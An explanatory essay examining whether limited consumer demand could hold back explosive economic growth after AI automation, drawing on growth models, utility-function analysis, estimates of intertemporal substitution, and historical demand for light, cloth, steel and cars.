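# Could satisfied demand limit economic growth after AI automates production?

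## The argument that demand could limit growth after automation

Economic growth is the yearly increase in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces. Production has always required some human labor, so the number of people has limited how fast it could grow. Machines that could do all the work of production, including building more machines, would remove this limit. In economists' standard models of such automation, production can grow ten or more times faster than it does now.

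Those models deal mainly with how much an economy can produce, not with how much people would want. A household with one refrigerator seldom wants a second. If demand for most products is similarly limited, growth might slow long before production reaches any technical limit. The economist Dietrich Vollrath made this objection in 2021. Part of it depends on how economists calculate growth rates, so this section explains that calculation first.

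### Output and its growth rate

Output is the total value of everything an economy produces in a year. The world's output is usually called gross world product. In a post for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, the researcher Tom Davidson explains that it also equals the world's total income, because whatever one person spends becomes someone else's income. It can double if twice as many people earn the same income, if the same number of people produce twice as much, or if they make better phones and laptops in the same numbers as before. Output includes newly built machines as well as food and haircuts.

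Nobody can add tonnes of wheat to haircuts. Economists therefore take the growth rate of each good's quantity and average these rates, giving each good a weight equal to its share of current spending. The result is real output growth, "real" meaning that a mere rise in prices does not count. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, writes the rule for consumption goods as a sum, which in slightly different notation is

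g = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

where gᵢ is the growth rate of good i's quantity, wᵢ is its share of spending, and the shares add up to one. If a good takes 20% of spending, producing 1% more of it adds 0.2% to the total.

Suppose an economy makes only food and haircuts. Food takes 80% of spending and its quantity grows by 5% a year, while haircuts take 20% and grow by 1%. Real output growth is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 1%, or 4.2%. If spending shifts until haircuts take 80% of it, and both quantities keep growing at the same rates, output growth falls to 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1%, or 1.8%. The economy's growth rate more than halves even though farms are no worse at producing food. Trammell warns for related reasons that measured growth can diverge from prosperity, so of two possible futures, the one with slower measured growth may be the better one to live in.

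*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as growth in gross world product of at least 30% a year. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900. The International Monetary Fund estimates that it grew by 3.5% in 2025 and forecasts 3.1% for 2026 (ABC News, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026). *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a slightly stricter definition, requiring output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a disaster does not count.

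An economy growing 30% a year doubles every two to three years, compared with every 20 to 30 years now. Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950 to electrify their factories and homes. Davidson notes that at ten times the pace, this would have taken seven years. Trammell, interviewed in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, calculated that 25 years of 30% growth would make the economy about 700 times as large. Much of the demand objection's appeal comes from how hard it is to picture what people would do with 700 times as much.

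### Why full automation could make growth explosive

Full automation is a state in which machines can do every productive task, including building machines and doing research. Without it, each additional machine eventually adds less to output. Davidson imagines giving a billion excellent laptops to the workers who could use them best. Output rises. Another billion raises it by less, and after ten billion, the next billion makes hardly any difference because nobody is left to use them. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital, where capital is the stock of machines, buildings and equipment. An AI system that can do the work of the person at the laptop removes the shortage of users.

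Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, show what happens then. In the simplest version, K is the number of machines and A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Leaving aside whatever people still produce, output Y is

Y = AK

People save a share s of output and turn it into new machines, and a fraction d of the old machines wears out each year. The stock of machines therefore grows by sAK − dK a year, a rate of sA − d. As long as A stays the same, output grows at that rate too. Economists call this the AK model.

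If each robot can build one robot a year (A = 1), half of output goes into new robots (s = 0.5), and none wear out, a thousand robots become 1,500 after one year, 2,250 after two and nearly 58,000 after ten. Output grows 50% a year without any new inventions. If a tenth of the robots wear out every year, growth is still 40%.

Inventions would speed up growth. Once each robot can build two robots a year, the same saving rate gives growth of 100%, and the growth rate keeps rising as long as A does. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the number of robots doubles in one year and triples in the next. Machines that do research could raise A, but Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research alone might not.

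Davidson also makes a historical argument. Ten thousand years ago, world output took something like 3,000 years to double, though the data for that period are very uncertain. Growth then sped up, he argues, because new ideas made it possible to feed more people, who then had more ideas. From about 1880, families in the richer countries had fewer children as they grew wealthier, which broke this feedback loop, and growth in those countries has been roughly steady since. Robots would restore the loop because an economy can use extra output to build more robots, even though extra output no longer leads to more people.

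Erdil and Besiroglu made a rough calculation of what this would require. They estimated that an AI system equal to one worker would cost about $15,000, based on the price of computing hardware and a best guess at how much computation a human brain performs. At that cost, with hardware prices and technology held constant, growth would pass 30% a year if the economy saved about a fifth of its output, which Western countries have done in the past. The estimate of the brain's computation is the weakest part of the calculation.

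A more general weakness of the AK model is its assumption that no other input limits what machines can produce. Trammell and Korinek therefore add land, meaning any natural resource in fixed supply, and give it 5% of income. Growth then settles at 20 times the rate of technological progress instead of accelerating without end, so progress of 1.5% a year would still bring growth of 30% a year. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a more recent model in which machines take over more tasks as data accumulates. In this model, data and capital together make output infinite in a finite time, which is impossible in a real economy. Davidson responds to results of this kind by arguing that every model stops applying at some point but may still be informative up to that point.

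Not all economists accept the supply-side case. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) describes Davidson's work and Erdil and Besiroglu's as useful thought experiments but limited in method. Charles Jones, whose models of research underlie much of this literature, expects AI to add only modestly to growth in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Even researchers sympathetic to the case are far from certain. Davidson estimated at least a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2100, with a central estimate of around 25%. Erdil and Besiroglu gave about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century, and Trammell thinks growth will more likely than not reach about ten times today's rate within five decades.

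The demand objection would apply even if all the machines were built and worked. In the robot example, half of output goes to consumers and that half grows by 50% a year, so after ten years people consume 58 times what they did at the start. The supply-side case therefore already includes an assumption about how much people want. The simple AK model just assumes that they will consume all of this output. Trammell and Korinek do consider whether people might lose interest in saving for more consumption. They conclude that this could stop growth from accelerating only if the value of extra consumption fell more and more steeply as people got richer.

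### Vollrath's objection

Vollrath, a growth economist, commented on Davidson's report in 2021 and accepted much of it. He estimated that if AI systems could replace people in all tasks, there was perhaps a 20% chance of explosive growth in productivity (output per unit of labour and capital), but about zero chance of explosive growth in output.

Leisure was one reason for the gap. If productivity grew by 30% a year and only a third of the gain reached wages, pay would rise by 10% a year and double about every seven years. Somebody who started work at 21 would earn four times as much by 35 and might well retire. If enough people did so, this could cancel the effect of higher productivity on output. This reason is much weaker under full automation, because production no longer depends on people working.

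Vollrath's other reason was about preferences, and it would still apply under full automation. He argued that people would eventually run out of reasons to buy another robot servant, just as they do with refrigerators. Even in an AK economy, households might choose to own fewer machines instead of accumulating more. He distinguished this from the weak demand of a recession, since he meant people who could afford more but don't want it. He also expected spending to shift towards whatever improves slowly, which he illustrated with a two-product example.

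These judgements date from 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, and "about zero" is hard to reconcile with something else Vollrath told Davidson. He was sure that productivity would eventually reach a maximum, but accepted that it might be 100 or even 1,000 times today's level. An economy growing by 30% a year takes almost 18 years to become 100 times as large and a little over 26 to become 1,000 times as large. If output kept pace with productivity, a maximum that high would allow about two decades of explosive growth. His estimate for output is therefore plausible only if demand slows growth well before the economy nears that maximum. Davidson replied by pointing to the world's poor, research and military rivalry, and Vollrath conceded some of this.

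### The premises of the objection

Vollrath made his case in comments and emails and did not lay it out step by step. For demand to prevent explosive growth in a fully automated economy, five things have to be true:

1. People's wants for any one good are limited.
2. As they satisfy those wants, they move their spending to goods whose quantity grows slowly.
3. New goods do not restore fast growth.
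4. Relative wants, whose satisfaction depends on what other people have, do not restore it either.
5. No other spending, such as investment, takes the place of consumption.

Limited wants alone would do little to slow growth. A household with enough refrigerators can spend its money on travel and medicine, and if machines raise the quantity of both by 30% a year, average growth is 30% however the household divides its budget. Growth falls below that only when the household spends money on something machines cannot multiply as fast, perhaps because the buyer wants a person to provide it. Trammell argues in the Epoch AI interview that slow-growing goods could hold back measured growth even after machines can do all the work.

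The list of goods is also not fixed. Anson Ho, who conducted that interview, observed that no number of loaves of bread in 1800 would persuade him to give up a modern laptop. A person may have enough of everything on sale one year and still want something that comes on sale the next. Relative wants are another problem for the objection. Someone who wants the largest house in the street will keep building for as long as the neighbours do, however large the houses already are.

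Demand includes investment as well as consumption. In the AK model, if people stop raising their consumption and save the rest of their income, the saving rate s rises and the economy grows faster. The objection therefore also requires a reason why people would stop building machines. The obvious reason is that machines are useless unless somebody eventually wants what they make, but this needs further support when machines can also do research or fight wars.

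Vollrath's argument is easy to confuse with another that also predicts weak demand after automation. Vollrath describes households that have the money to buy more but no longer want to. The other argument is that if machines take over most work and wages collapse, many people may want more goods but have no income to buy them. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas asks who would then buy the extra output, and whether firms that expect few customers would keep investing. Such an economy would produce less than it could while many people still went without.

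## Satiation, bounded utility and diminishing returns

As in Vollrath's refrigerator example, a household can have enough of one product. Whether people could have enough of everything depends on how the value of extra consumption shrinks as they get richer. Economists describe this with a utility function, u(C), which measures how well off a person is when consuming an amount C. The simplest growth models treat all goods as one, so C is a single quantity. Marginal utility is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption, and in nearly all growth models it falls as consumption rises.

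The elasticity of marginal utility, θ, measures how fast it falls. It is the percentage fall in marginal utility when consumption rises by 1%. If θ is 2, a person whose consumption rises by 1% values the next unit about 2% less than before. The online course notes *Neoclassical Growth* give the general formula

θ = −u″(C) × C / u′(C)

where u′ is marginal utility and u″ is the rate at which it changes. Nothing in the formula requires θ to be the same for rich and poor people.

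### Four utility functions

The only one of the four functions in which people can have enough is the quadratic:

u(C) = C − βC²/2

With quadratic utility, the marginal utility of consumption C is 1 − βC, which reaches zero when C = 1/β. If β is 0.1, a person consuming 10 units wants nothing more, and an eleventh unit would make that person worse off. Economists call this level a bliss point, and a person who has reached it is satiated. *Secular Satiation* (Saint-Paul, 2017) builds a growth model on this utility function, but most economists avoid it. The usual reason, given in the lecture notes *Consumption and Saving*, is that marginal utility does not stay positive at every level of consumption.

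The standard choice is a power function:

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

Here θ is a fixed number. Growiec and Prettner (2025) point out in *The Economics of p(doom)* that utility can never exceed 1/(θ − 1) when θ is above 1. With θ = 2, utility is 1 − 1/C, which gives 0.5 at a consumption of 2, 0.9 at 10 and 0.999 at 1,000, and never reaches 1. Economists call such utility bounded. It differs from satiation because another unit of consumption always adds some utility. *Consumption and Saving* recommends the power function as the most convenient form, but convenience is a weak basis for predicting how extremely rich people would behave.

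Exponential utility also has a ceiling, but people approach it much faster:

u(C) = −e^(−aC)

Utility here rises towards zero. Each additional unit of consumption cuts marginal utility by the same proportion, which is 86% if a = 2. A 1% rise in consumption amounts to more units for a rich person than for a poor one, so it cuts marginal utility by a larger percentage. θ equals aC, so it rises tenfold when consumption does. *Consumption with Constant Absolute Risk Aversion (CARA) Utility*, a set of notes from Johns Hopkins University, applies a version of this function to saving decisions.

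Logarithmic utility, u(C) = ln C, has no upper limit. Every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so going from 1,000 units to 2,000 adds as much utility as going from one to two. Logarithmic utility has a constant θ of 1 and is the limit of the power function as θ approaches 1.

### How much people save

A household can consume one unit less this year and buy machines with it. The machines earn a return r, so the household can consume 1 + r extra units next year. It is somewhat impatient, so it discounts next year's utility at a rate ρ. Saving the unit lowers utility by u′(C₁) this year and adds (1 + r)u′(C₂)/(1 + ρ) in discounted utility next year, where C₁ and C₂ are consumption in the two years.

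If the gain is larger than the cost, the household should save more. Doing so lowers consumption now and raises it next year, which raises the cost of saving another unit and reduces the gain. The household has saved the right amount when the two are equal:

u′(C₁) = (1 + r) u′(C₂) / (1 + ρ)

Marginal utility therefore has to fall from one year to the next at a rate of about r − ρ. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, derive this result without assuming any particular utility function. Each 1% of growth in consumption lowers marginal utility by θ per cent, so consumption has to grow at the rate

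g = (r − ρ) / θ

Economists call this the Euler equation. It is exact when people adjust their saving continuously.

Suppose full automation raises the return on capital to 50% a year and people discount future utility by 1% a year. Marginal utility must then fall by 49% a year. Consumption therefore grows by 49% a year with logarithmic utility (θ = 1), by 24.5% with θ = 2, and by about 12% with θ = 4. Utility has a ceiling in the last two cases, but consumption still grows at these rates indefinitely.

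People close to a ceiling on utility still have as much reason to save as they had when they were poor. With θ = 2, an extra unit is worth only a millionth as much to a household consuming 1,000 units as to a household consuming one. This makes both the benefit of saving and the sacrifice it requires a million times smaller, so the balance between them stays the same.

The Euler equation also explains the saving rate, which is an assumption in the AK model. If each machine can build half a machine a year and none wear out, the return is 50% and output grows at half the saving rate. People must then save 98% of output for growth of 49%, 49% of output for growth of 24.5%, and about a quarter of output for growth of 12%. The 98% saving rate implied by θ = 1 is far above that of any country today, which is one reason to doubt that θ is that low.

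A high θ slows growth, even though the ceiling does not stop it. Growth of 24.5%, which compounds to about 28% over a full year, is just short of explosive. The formula gives 30% growth only if the return on capital is 61% with θ = 2, or 121% with θ = 4.

### When growth does fade

With exponential utility, θ = aC, so θ rises with consumption. Substituting this into the Euler equation gives g = (r − ρ)/(aC). Consumption therefore rises by a fixed amount each year, (r − ρ)/a, instead of by a fixed percentage. With a = 2 and the same return and impatience as before, it rises by 0.245 units a year.

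A household that starts at C = 1 therefore begins with growth of 24.5%, the same as a household with power utility and θ = 2. After 40 years it consumes 10.8 units and growth has fallen to about 2.3%. After 100 years it consumes 25.5 units and growth is about 1%. At 1,000 units, another 1% of growth would mean ten more units, each of which cuts marginal utility by 86%, so the consumption gained next year would be worth almost nothing compared with the consumption given up this year.

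The table compares four households that start with C = 1 and θ = 2, and therefore with growth of 24.5%. They differ only in how θ changes as they get richer.

| Utility function | θ at consumption C | Consumption after 40 years | Consumption after 100 years | Growth after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 | about 18,000 | about 44 billion | 24.5% |
| Slowly rising θ | 2 + ln C | about 97 | about 3,300 | 4.9% |
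| Exponential | 2C | 10.8 | 25.5 | 1.0% |
| Quadratic, bliss point at 1.5 | rises without limit as C nears 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0% |

No real economy could become 44 billion times as large in a century. The figure implies only that something other than demand would have to limit growth.

The households with power and exponential utility both have a ceiling on their utility, so the ceiling cannot explain why their growth differs. Growth continues at a steady rate or better if θ stays below some finite limit as consumption grows. If θ rises without limit and the return on capital stays the same, growth fades towards zero. Every utility function whose θ rises without limit has a ceiling, but many functions with a ceiling have a constant θ. Vollrath's argument therefore requires people to become less and less willing to wait for additional consumption as they get richer, in addition to there being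 a limit on how much they can get out of consumption.

The second row of the table is an intermediate case, in which θ rises by 1 each time consumption grows by a factor of about 2.7. Growth falls below 8% within 40 years and keeps falling, but people still consume 3,300 times as much at the end of the century as at the start. Demand can therefore prevent explosive growth for most of a century without anyone being close to having enough.

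### If the return on capital keeps rising

All of these figures are calculated with the return, r, fixed at 50%. If machines also improve other machines, r could keep rising, and growth would rise too if θ stayed constant. At θ = 2, a return of 100% gives growth of 49.5%, and a return of 200% gives 99.5%.

*Data-Driven Automation* models households that save according to the Euler equation, and finds that output becomes infinite in a finite time whether θ is above or below 1. As output explodes, the share that households save approaches 1/((1 + η)θ), where η is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how strongly additional data raises the productivity of machines. With η = 0.5, households would end up saving a third of output if θ is 2 and a sixth if θ is 4. A higher θ means that people save less, which delays the explosion but does not prevent it, because in this model any saving rate that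 stays above some positive minimum is enough to produce it.

Satiation is much harder to overcome with exponential utility. To keep growth at 24.5%, r − ρ would have to rise in proportion to consumption. The return would need to be 491% a year once consumption was ten times its starting level, and about 49,000% once it was a thousand times that level, which means each machine would have to build 490 more every year. Trammell and Korinek thought satiation could stop growth from accelerating only in this kind of case.

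### Costs that do not shrink

In the Euler equation, the only cost of growth is the consumption that people give up today, which they value less as they get richer. Other costs may not shrink in this way. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should run an AI system that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones chose the 1% for illustration.

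With logarithmic utility, the society should stop after 40 years, when consumption is 55 times as high and the total risk of extinction has reached one in three. With θ = 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk has reached 4%. Extra consumption soon loses most of its value to people with θ = 2, but being alive does not, so they would give up growth for safety long before they were satiated.

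In a second version of the model, the AI system carries a one-time risk of extinction when people first use it. With θ = 2, a society should accept a risk of at most 4.9% in return for growth of 10% a year, and only 7.1% even for immediate infinite consumption. With θ close to 1, these limits rise to 35% and 93%. For growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%, Growiec and Prettner similarly find that the acceptable risk falls from about 45% at θ = 1 to about 0.3% at θ = 1.5.

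Both papers calculate what growth is worth and take the growth rate that AI would bring as given, so neither shows that people with bounded utility would stop saving. Trammell and Jones also remark that even explosive growth in consumption adds little to welfare if utility has a fixed ceiling. Jones's first model does suggest that a ceiling could limit growth if a society decided that more growth was not worth the danger. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make this decision, rather than society as a whole, and these people may be unusually willing to take risks.

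### Estimates of θ

Economists usually estimate θ from how consumption responds to the return on saving. According to the Euler equation, if the return rises by one percentage point, consumption growth should rise by 1/θ percentage points. Economists call 1/θ the elasticity of intertemporal substitution because it describes how readily people exchange consumption today for consumption later.

The largest survey of such estimates, *Publication Bias in Measuring Intertemporal Substitution* (Havranek 2013), collected 2,735 of them from 169 published studies. Their average is 0.5, which corresponds to θ = 2. But the least precise estimates tended to be the largest, as one would expect if researchers often left negative or statistically insignificant results unpublished. Havranek calculated that as many as three quarters of the negative estimates could be missing.

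Correcting for this bias reduces the average for estimates from national data to zero. Taken literally, a zero would mean that people do not respond to the return on saving, so consumption would not grow even at a return of 50%. Havranek puts more trust in estimates for households that own financial assets, because the Euler equation need not hold for people who take no part in asset markets. The corrected average for asset owners is 0.3 to 0.4, or a θ of about 2.5 to 3.3, which implies consumption growth of 15% to 20% a year at a return of 50%. Havranek also concludes that the evidence does not support elasticities above 0.8. This means it does not support values of θ below 1.25, including logarithmic utility, where θ is 1.

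Other estimates of θ are quite different. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation model of how AI automation affects the economy, sets θ at about 1.5. *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle* (2026) fits several models to the way consumption reacts to oil price shocks and estimates an elasticity of about 0.1, or θ = 10. It cites a similarly low elasticity from Norwegian data on how people responded to wealth taxes. With a return of 50%, consumption would grow by 33% a year if θ is 1.5 but by only 5% if θ is 10. Current estimates of θ are too far apart to settle whether growth would be explosive at this return.

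Estimates of risk aversion do not narrow the range much. Economists sometimes use them because θ in the power function also describes how strongly people dislike risk. In *People Are Less Risk-Averse Than Economists Think*, Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova collected 1,021 estimates from studies that separate risk aversion from willingness to wait. After correcting for publication bias, they put average risk aversion at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. However, the Euler equation depends on people's willingness to wait, and the two need not be equal.

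### Incomes a thousand times higher

None of these estimates come from people a thousand times as rich as people today. The four households in the table all have θ = 2 at the start, so a researcher who observed them only at that point could not tell which would later lose interest in growth.

Comparing countries gives some information about whether θ changes with income. Jones notes that US living standards are around 50 times those in the least developed countries. If everyone had the same exponential utility function and θ were 2 for Americans, it would be 0.04 in the poorest countries, where people would hardly mind going without today to consume more later.

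In *Cross-country heterogeneity in intertemporal substitution*, Havranek, Horvath and colleagues (2015) compared estimates for 104 countries and found that households in rich countries shift consumption between years more readily than households in poor ones. Measured θ therefore falls as income rises, whereas exponential utility implies that it should rise, so exponential utility describes today's incomes poorly. Epoch AI assumes that the trend will continue, which is partly why it uses a low θ of 1.5.

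That extrapolation is risky. Havranek and colleagues found that participation in the stock market also explains much of the difference between countries. Poor households may save little because they have nowhere safe to invest or because they cannot cut back on food this year. Additional income would do little to reduce either problem for someone who is already rich. If θ fell for these reasons, it could level off or rise again at incomes nobody has yet reached.

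New products make the estimates even harder to interpret. In the talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell argues that people save partly because they expect to buy products that do not exist yet. Suppose the return on saving exceeds impatience by three percentage points and consumption grows by 2% a year. The Euler equation then gives θ = 1.5. If the range of products also grows by 1% a year, consumption of each product grows by only 1%, and θ for a fixed range of products is 3.

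Trammell thinks this could help explain why investors seem to have a high θ when choosing between shares and bonds but a low one when deciding how much to save. Expensive habits, or a wish to keep up with richer neighbours, could have the same effect. Estimates based on saving therefore reflect how quickly new products appeared in the past. If new products appeared more slowly after automation, people would lose interest in further consumption sooner than the estimates imply.

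## What happened to demand when single goods became very cheap

Vollrath's objection starts from the premise that people want only a limited amount of any one good. Economists can test this, because some goods have already become thousands of times cheaper and records of what people bought as prices fell go back more than two centuries. They summarise such records with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1%. If it is above 1, a price cut raises total spending on the good. If it is between 0 and 1, people buy more of the good but spend less on it.

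### Artificial light

The economist Luis Garicano used light as an example to argue that human demand will limit AI's effect on growth. In a post quoted in New Savanna's *AI and economic growth* (2025), he reasoned that a sector keeps its share of the economy only if people buy proportionally more as the price falls. The price of light had fallen by a factor of roughly 40,000 by the 1990s, according to Imas in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, but Garicano wrote that people use "maybe 100x" as much light as in 1800, not 40,000 times as much. Imas adds that additional light has almost no value once every room is bright enough.

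Fouquet and Pearson (2012), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, reconstructed the British figures from records of candles, gas, kerosene and electricity. They measured light in lumen-hours. A wax candle gives off about 13 lumens and a 60-watt bulb about 700. The last column of the table is their price of light times their figure for use, divided by income.

| Year | Price per million lumen-hours (£, 2000 prices) | Income per head (£, 2000 prices) | Light used per head (lumen-hours a year) | Share of income spent on light |
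|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 8,000 | 1,750 | 1,100 | 0.5% |
| 1850 | 2,600 | 1,500 | 13,000 | 2.3% |
| 1900 | 250 | 3,200 | 255,000 | 2.0% |
| 1950 | 18 | 5,400 | 3.1 million | 1.0% |
| 2000 | 2.50 | 17,000 | 13 million | 0.2% |

In 1800 the average person used as much light each day as one candle gives in 14 minutes. In 2000 the average person used as much as two 60-watt bulbs burning day and night, counting light outside the home. Use per person rose about 12,000-fold while the price fell 3,200-fold. With population growth, total use rose about 40,000-fold. Fouquet and Pearson's earlier *Seven centuries of energy services* (2006) gives lower figures, 6,500-fold per person and 25,000-fold in total, but both are far above Garicano's hundredfold.

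His figure may come from a Yale scholar's estimate, which the economics blog Econlife repeats. The figure is hard to reconcile with the spending shares that Econlife's *The light side of economic growth* (2018) takes from the economist William Nordhaus. Middle-class urban households spent about 4% of their income on light in 1800 and less than 1% in the 1990s. If the price fell 40,000-fold and the share fell to a quarter, a household with an unchanged income would use 10,000 times as much light. If its use had increased only a hundredfold, it would spend just 0.01% of its income on light.

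Garicano's conclusion is better supported than his number, but only for the twentieth century. Between 1800 and 1900, the price of light fell 32-fold and use per head rose about 230-fold, so the share of income spent on light grew. Between 1900 and 2000, the price fell 100-fold and incomes rose fivefold, but use rose only about 50-fold, so the share fell by 90%.

Fouquet and Pearson also estimated elasticities over overlapping fifty-year periods. The price elasticity was 1.2 around 1800, reached 1.7 in the 1860s and was 0.6 in the 2000s. The income elasticity, the percentage rise in demand when income rises by 1%, rose from 0.5 around 1800 to 3.3 in the 1880s and 1890s, then fell to 0.3. They suggest that at first a little extra light only made household chores easier. Once gas and kerosene lamps were good enough, people could work, study and meet friends after dark, and they wanted far more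 light. An economist who measured an income elasticity of 0.5 in 1800 might have concluded that people were close to having enough light, a few decades before demand began to grow rapidly.

These elasticities are rough. Fouquet and Pearson found large negative income elasticities for around 1850 to 1870, which they could not explain and discarded. They also warn that their results may partly reflect their method. The table shows the same rise and fall in the share without relying on these estimates.

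By contrast, a study by Tsao and colleagues, reported in Intagliata's *Lower Cost Lighting May Not Lower Cost*, found that spending on lighting had stayed at a constant percentage of GDP for three centuries. Fouquet and Pearson doubt that elasticities stayed the same through such different stages of development. A share that moves between 0.2% and 2.3% can look constant beside a price that changes several thousandfold, but changes of that size in the share matter for growth. If the quantity of light grew by 30% a year, it would add 0.6 percentage points to output growth at a share of 2%, but only 0.06 at 0.2%.

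The economist Arnold Kling disliked the light bulb example for another reason. In a reply to Garicano, reprinted by New Savanna, he argued that the light bulb was not a general-purpose technology that raised productivity everywhere. He still accepted the underlying point because, he said, productivity in food and manufactured goods has grown faster than demand for many decades.

### Cotton cloth, steel and cars

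Bessen (2017), in *Automation and Jobs*, found a similar rise and fall in three American industries. He measured consumption per head by adding net imports to the yards of cloth, tons of steel and number of cars and trucks produced, then dividing by the population. He compared this with output per hour of work, reasoning that prices in competitive markets fall as productivity rises.

Demand for all three goods was very elastic at first and hardly elastic by the end. The elasticity fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for motor vehicles.

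During the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold, but Americans bought 100 times as much cotton cloth, so the mills hired more workers. Later, demand did not keep up with productivity growth, and the industry that wove cotton and synthetic cloth went from over 300,000 production workers in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. Bessen attributes 71% of the textile jobs lost since 1950, and 80% of those lost in steel, to productivity growing faster than demand. Trade was another cause, and the main one in textiles after 1995.

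His explanation is that people have many uses for cloth and value some more than others. In the early nineteenth century the average adult owned one set of clothing, as Bessen notes in a shorter article, also called *Automation and jobs*. Cheaper cloth paid for a second set, then a full closet, then curtains and upholstery. People buy cloth for every use that is worth more to them than the price, so the quantity they buy at price p is

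D(p) = γ(1 − F(p))

where F(p) is the share of possible uses worth less than p, and γ is the quantity people would take if cloth were free. If productivity rises by 1% and the price falls by 1%, the quantity sold rises by ε%, where ε is the price elasticity. Each unit needs 1% less labour, so employment changes by about (ε − 1)%. It grows while ε is above 1 and shrinks afterwards.

Bessen shows that ε falls in this way for several common distributions of values. The arithmetic is simplest for the exponential distribution. With suitable units, the share of uses worth more than p is e^(−p), and ε equals p.

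| Price | Elasticity | Quantity, as a share of the ceiling γ | Employment and spending, as a share of their peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.7% | 9% |
| 3 | 3 | 5% | 41% |
| 1 | 1 | 37% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 74% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 90% | 25% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 99% | 3% |

At a price of 5, hardly any uses of the good are worth the price, and a price cut makes many more worthwhile. At 0.1, people already buy the good for nine tenths of their uses for it. Employment and spending move together in this example because the price covers only labour and wages stay the same.

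Bessen's lognormal version of the model explains more than 98% of the variation in consumption of each good. This close fit does not prove that demand has a ceiling, because the model assumes one. The evidence that elasticity fell is stronger, because Bessen also ruled out a constant elasticity using a simpler curve that does not impose a ceiling.

Bessen's data may understate demand because he did not adjust for quality. A car built in 1910 and one built in 2007 each count as one vehicle, so a family that replaces a basic car with a far better one adds nothing to measured demand. His main estimates are also harder to interpret because he explains consumption by productivity alone, which mixes the effect of lower prices with that of higher incomes.

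### Rich and poor households

Economists can also compare households with different incomes in the same year. A graph of spending on a good against income is called an Engel curve. Where the curve is flat, richer households spend no more on the good than slightly poorer ones. In *The evolution of Engel curves and its implications for structural change theory*, Moneta and Chai (2014) used British household surveys to examine how common this flattening is and whether the curves change over time.

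In Saint-Paul's summary of their results, many of the curves peaked and then declined. The curve for travel services did so in both 1968 and 1988. The 1968 curves for leisure goods and household goods levelled off without a clear peak. A decline could mean that rich households switch to something better, as they might from buses to cars, but Saint-Paul finds that implausible for travel.

The curves also shifted. In 1968, spending on leisure services peaked at a certain income, but in later years it had no peak. Saint-Paul thinks this is probably because the category had come to include new kinds of service, which gave richer households more to buy. The energy curve also lost its peak between 1968 and 1978, but the more obvious cause there is the rise in oil prices.

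A peak in the 1968 curve therefore shows only that richer households did not spend more on what was on sale in 1968, at that year's prices. It is weak evidence of what the same households would have bought in 1988. Saint-Paul's explanation for leisure services is an interpretation that the curves alone cannot confirm.

### Demand for AI services

AI services are at a much earlier stage than cloth or steel. The "AI economy" in the United States is growing by 2,000% a year, according to a paper by economists at the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada, as reported in the newsletter Import AI. At that rate it would be 21 times as large after one year.

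Better models and first-time customers raise use even when prices stay the same, so this growth rate is not a price elasticity. To isolate the effect of price, a researcher would have to observe how use of a model changed when only its price changed, and rule out that customers had switched from a rival.

Even with a precise elasticity, one could not predict much about the eventual ceiling on demand. In Bessen's model the ceiling γ multiplies demand at every price, so it cancels out of the percentage changes used to calculate elasticity. Two markets can therefore have the same elasticity today even if one will eventually grow ten times as large as the other. American demand for cars had an elasticity of almost 7 in 1910, and no one could have predicted from that figure that it would be 0.15 a century later.

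Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, limits his predictions about AI to ten or twenty years because he thinks the markets for financial, health and other services could become saturated if AI quickly makes these services cheaper or better, even though demand for them may be highly elastic now. He also expects that AI may create new products, and demand for those is much harder to predict.

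### Falling shares, flat quantities and satiation

Light, cloth and leisure services are all cited as things people eventually have enough of, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

A falling share of spending is the weakest evidence that demand has been satisfied. Between 1950 and 2000, the share of British income spent on light fell from 1% to 0.2%, yet each person used four times as much light. Lighting became a small part of the economy, but demand for it was not satisfied, since with a price elasticity of 0.6, halving the price again would raise use by about 50%. In the extreme case, a good becomes free and drops out of GDP. Garicano described this possibility for medical and legal services in an interview with Epoch AI, and noted that people would be much better off.

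Flat consumption is stronger evidence that demand is satisfied, but it may not last. British use of light was fairly flat in the last quarter of the twentieth century and then began to rise again. Quality can also rise while the quantity stays flat, and Bessen's count of vehicles doesn't measure that improvement.

Cotton cloth comes closest to true satiation, the point at which people would gain nothing from another unit even if it were free. Its price had fallen roughly a thousandfold over two centuries, and at an elasticity of 0.02, halving it again would raise consumption by only about 1.4%. People evidently had few unmet uses for plain cloth by then, although they may still have wanted better clothes.

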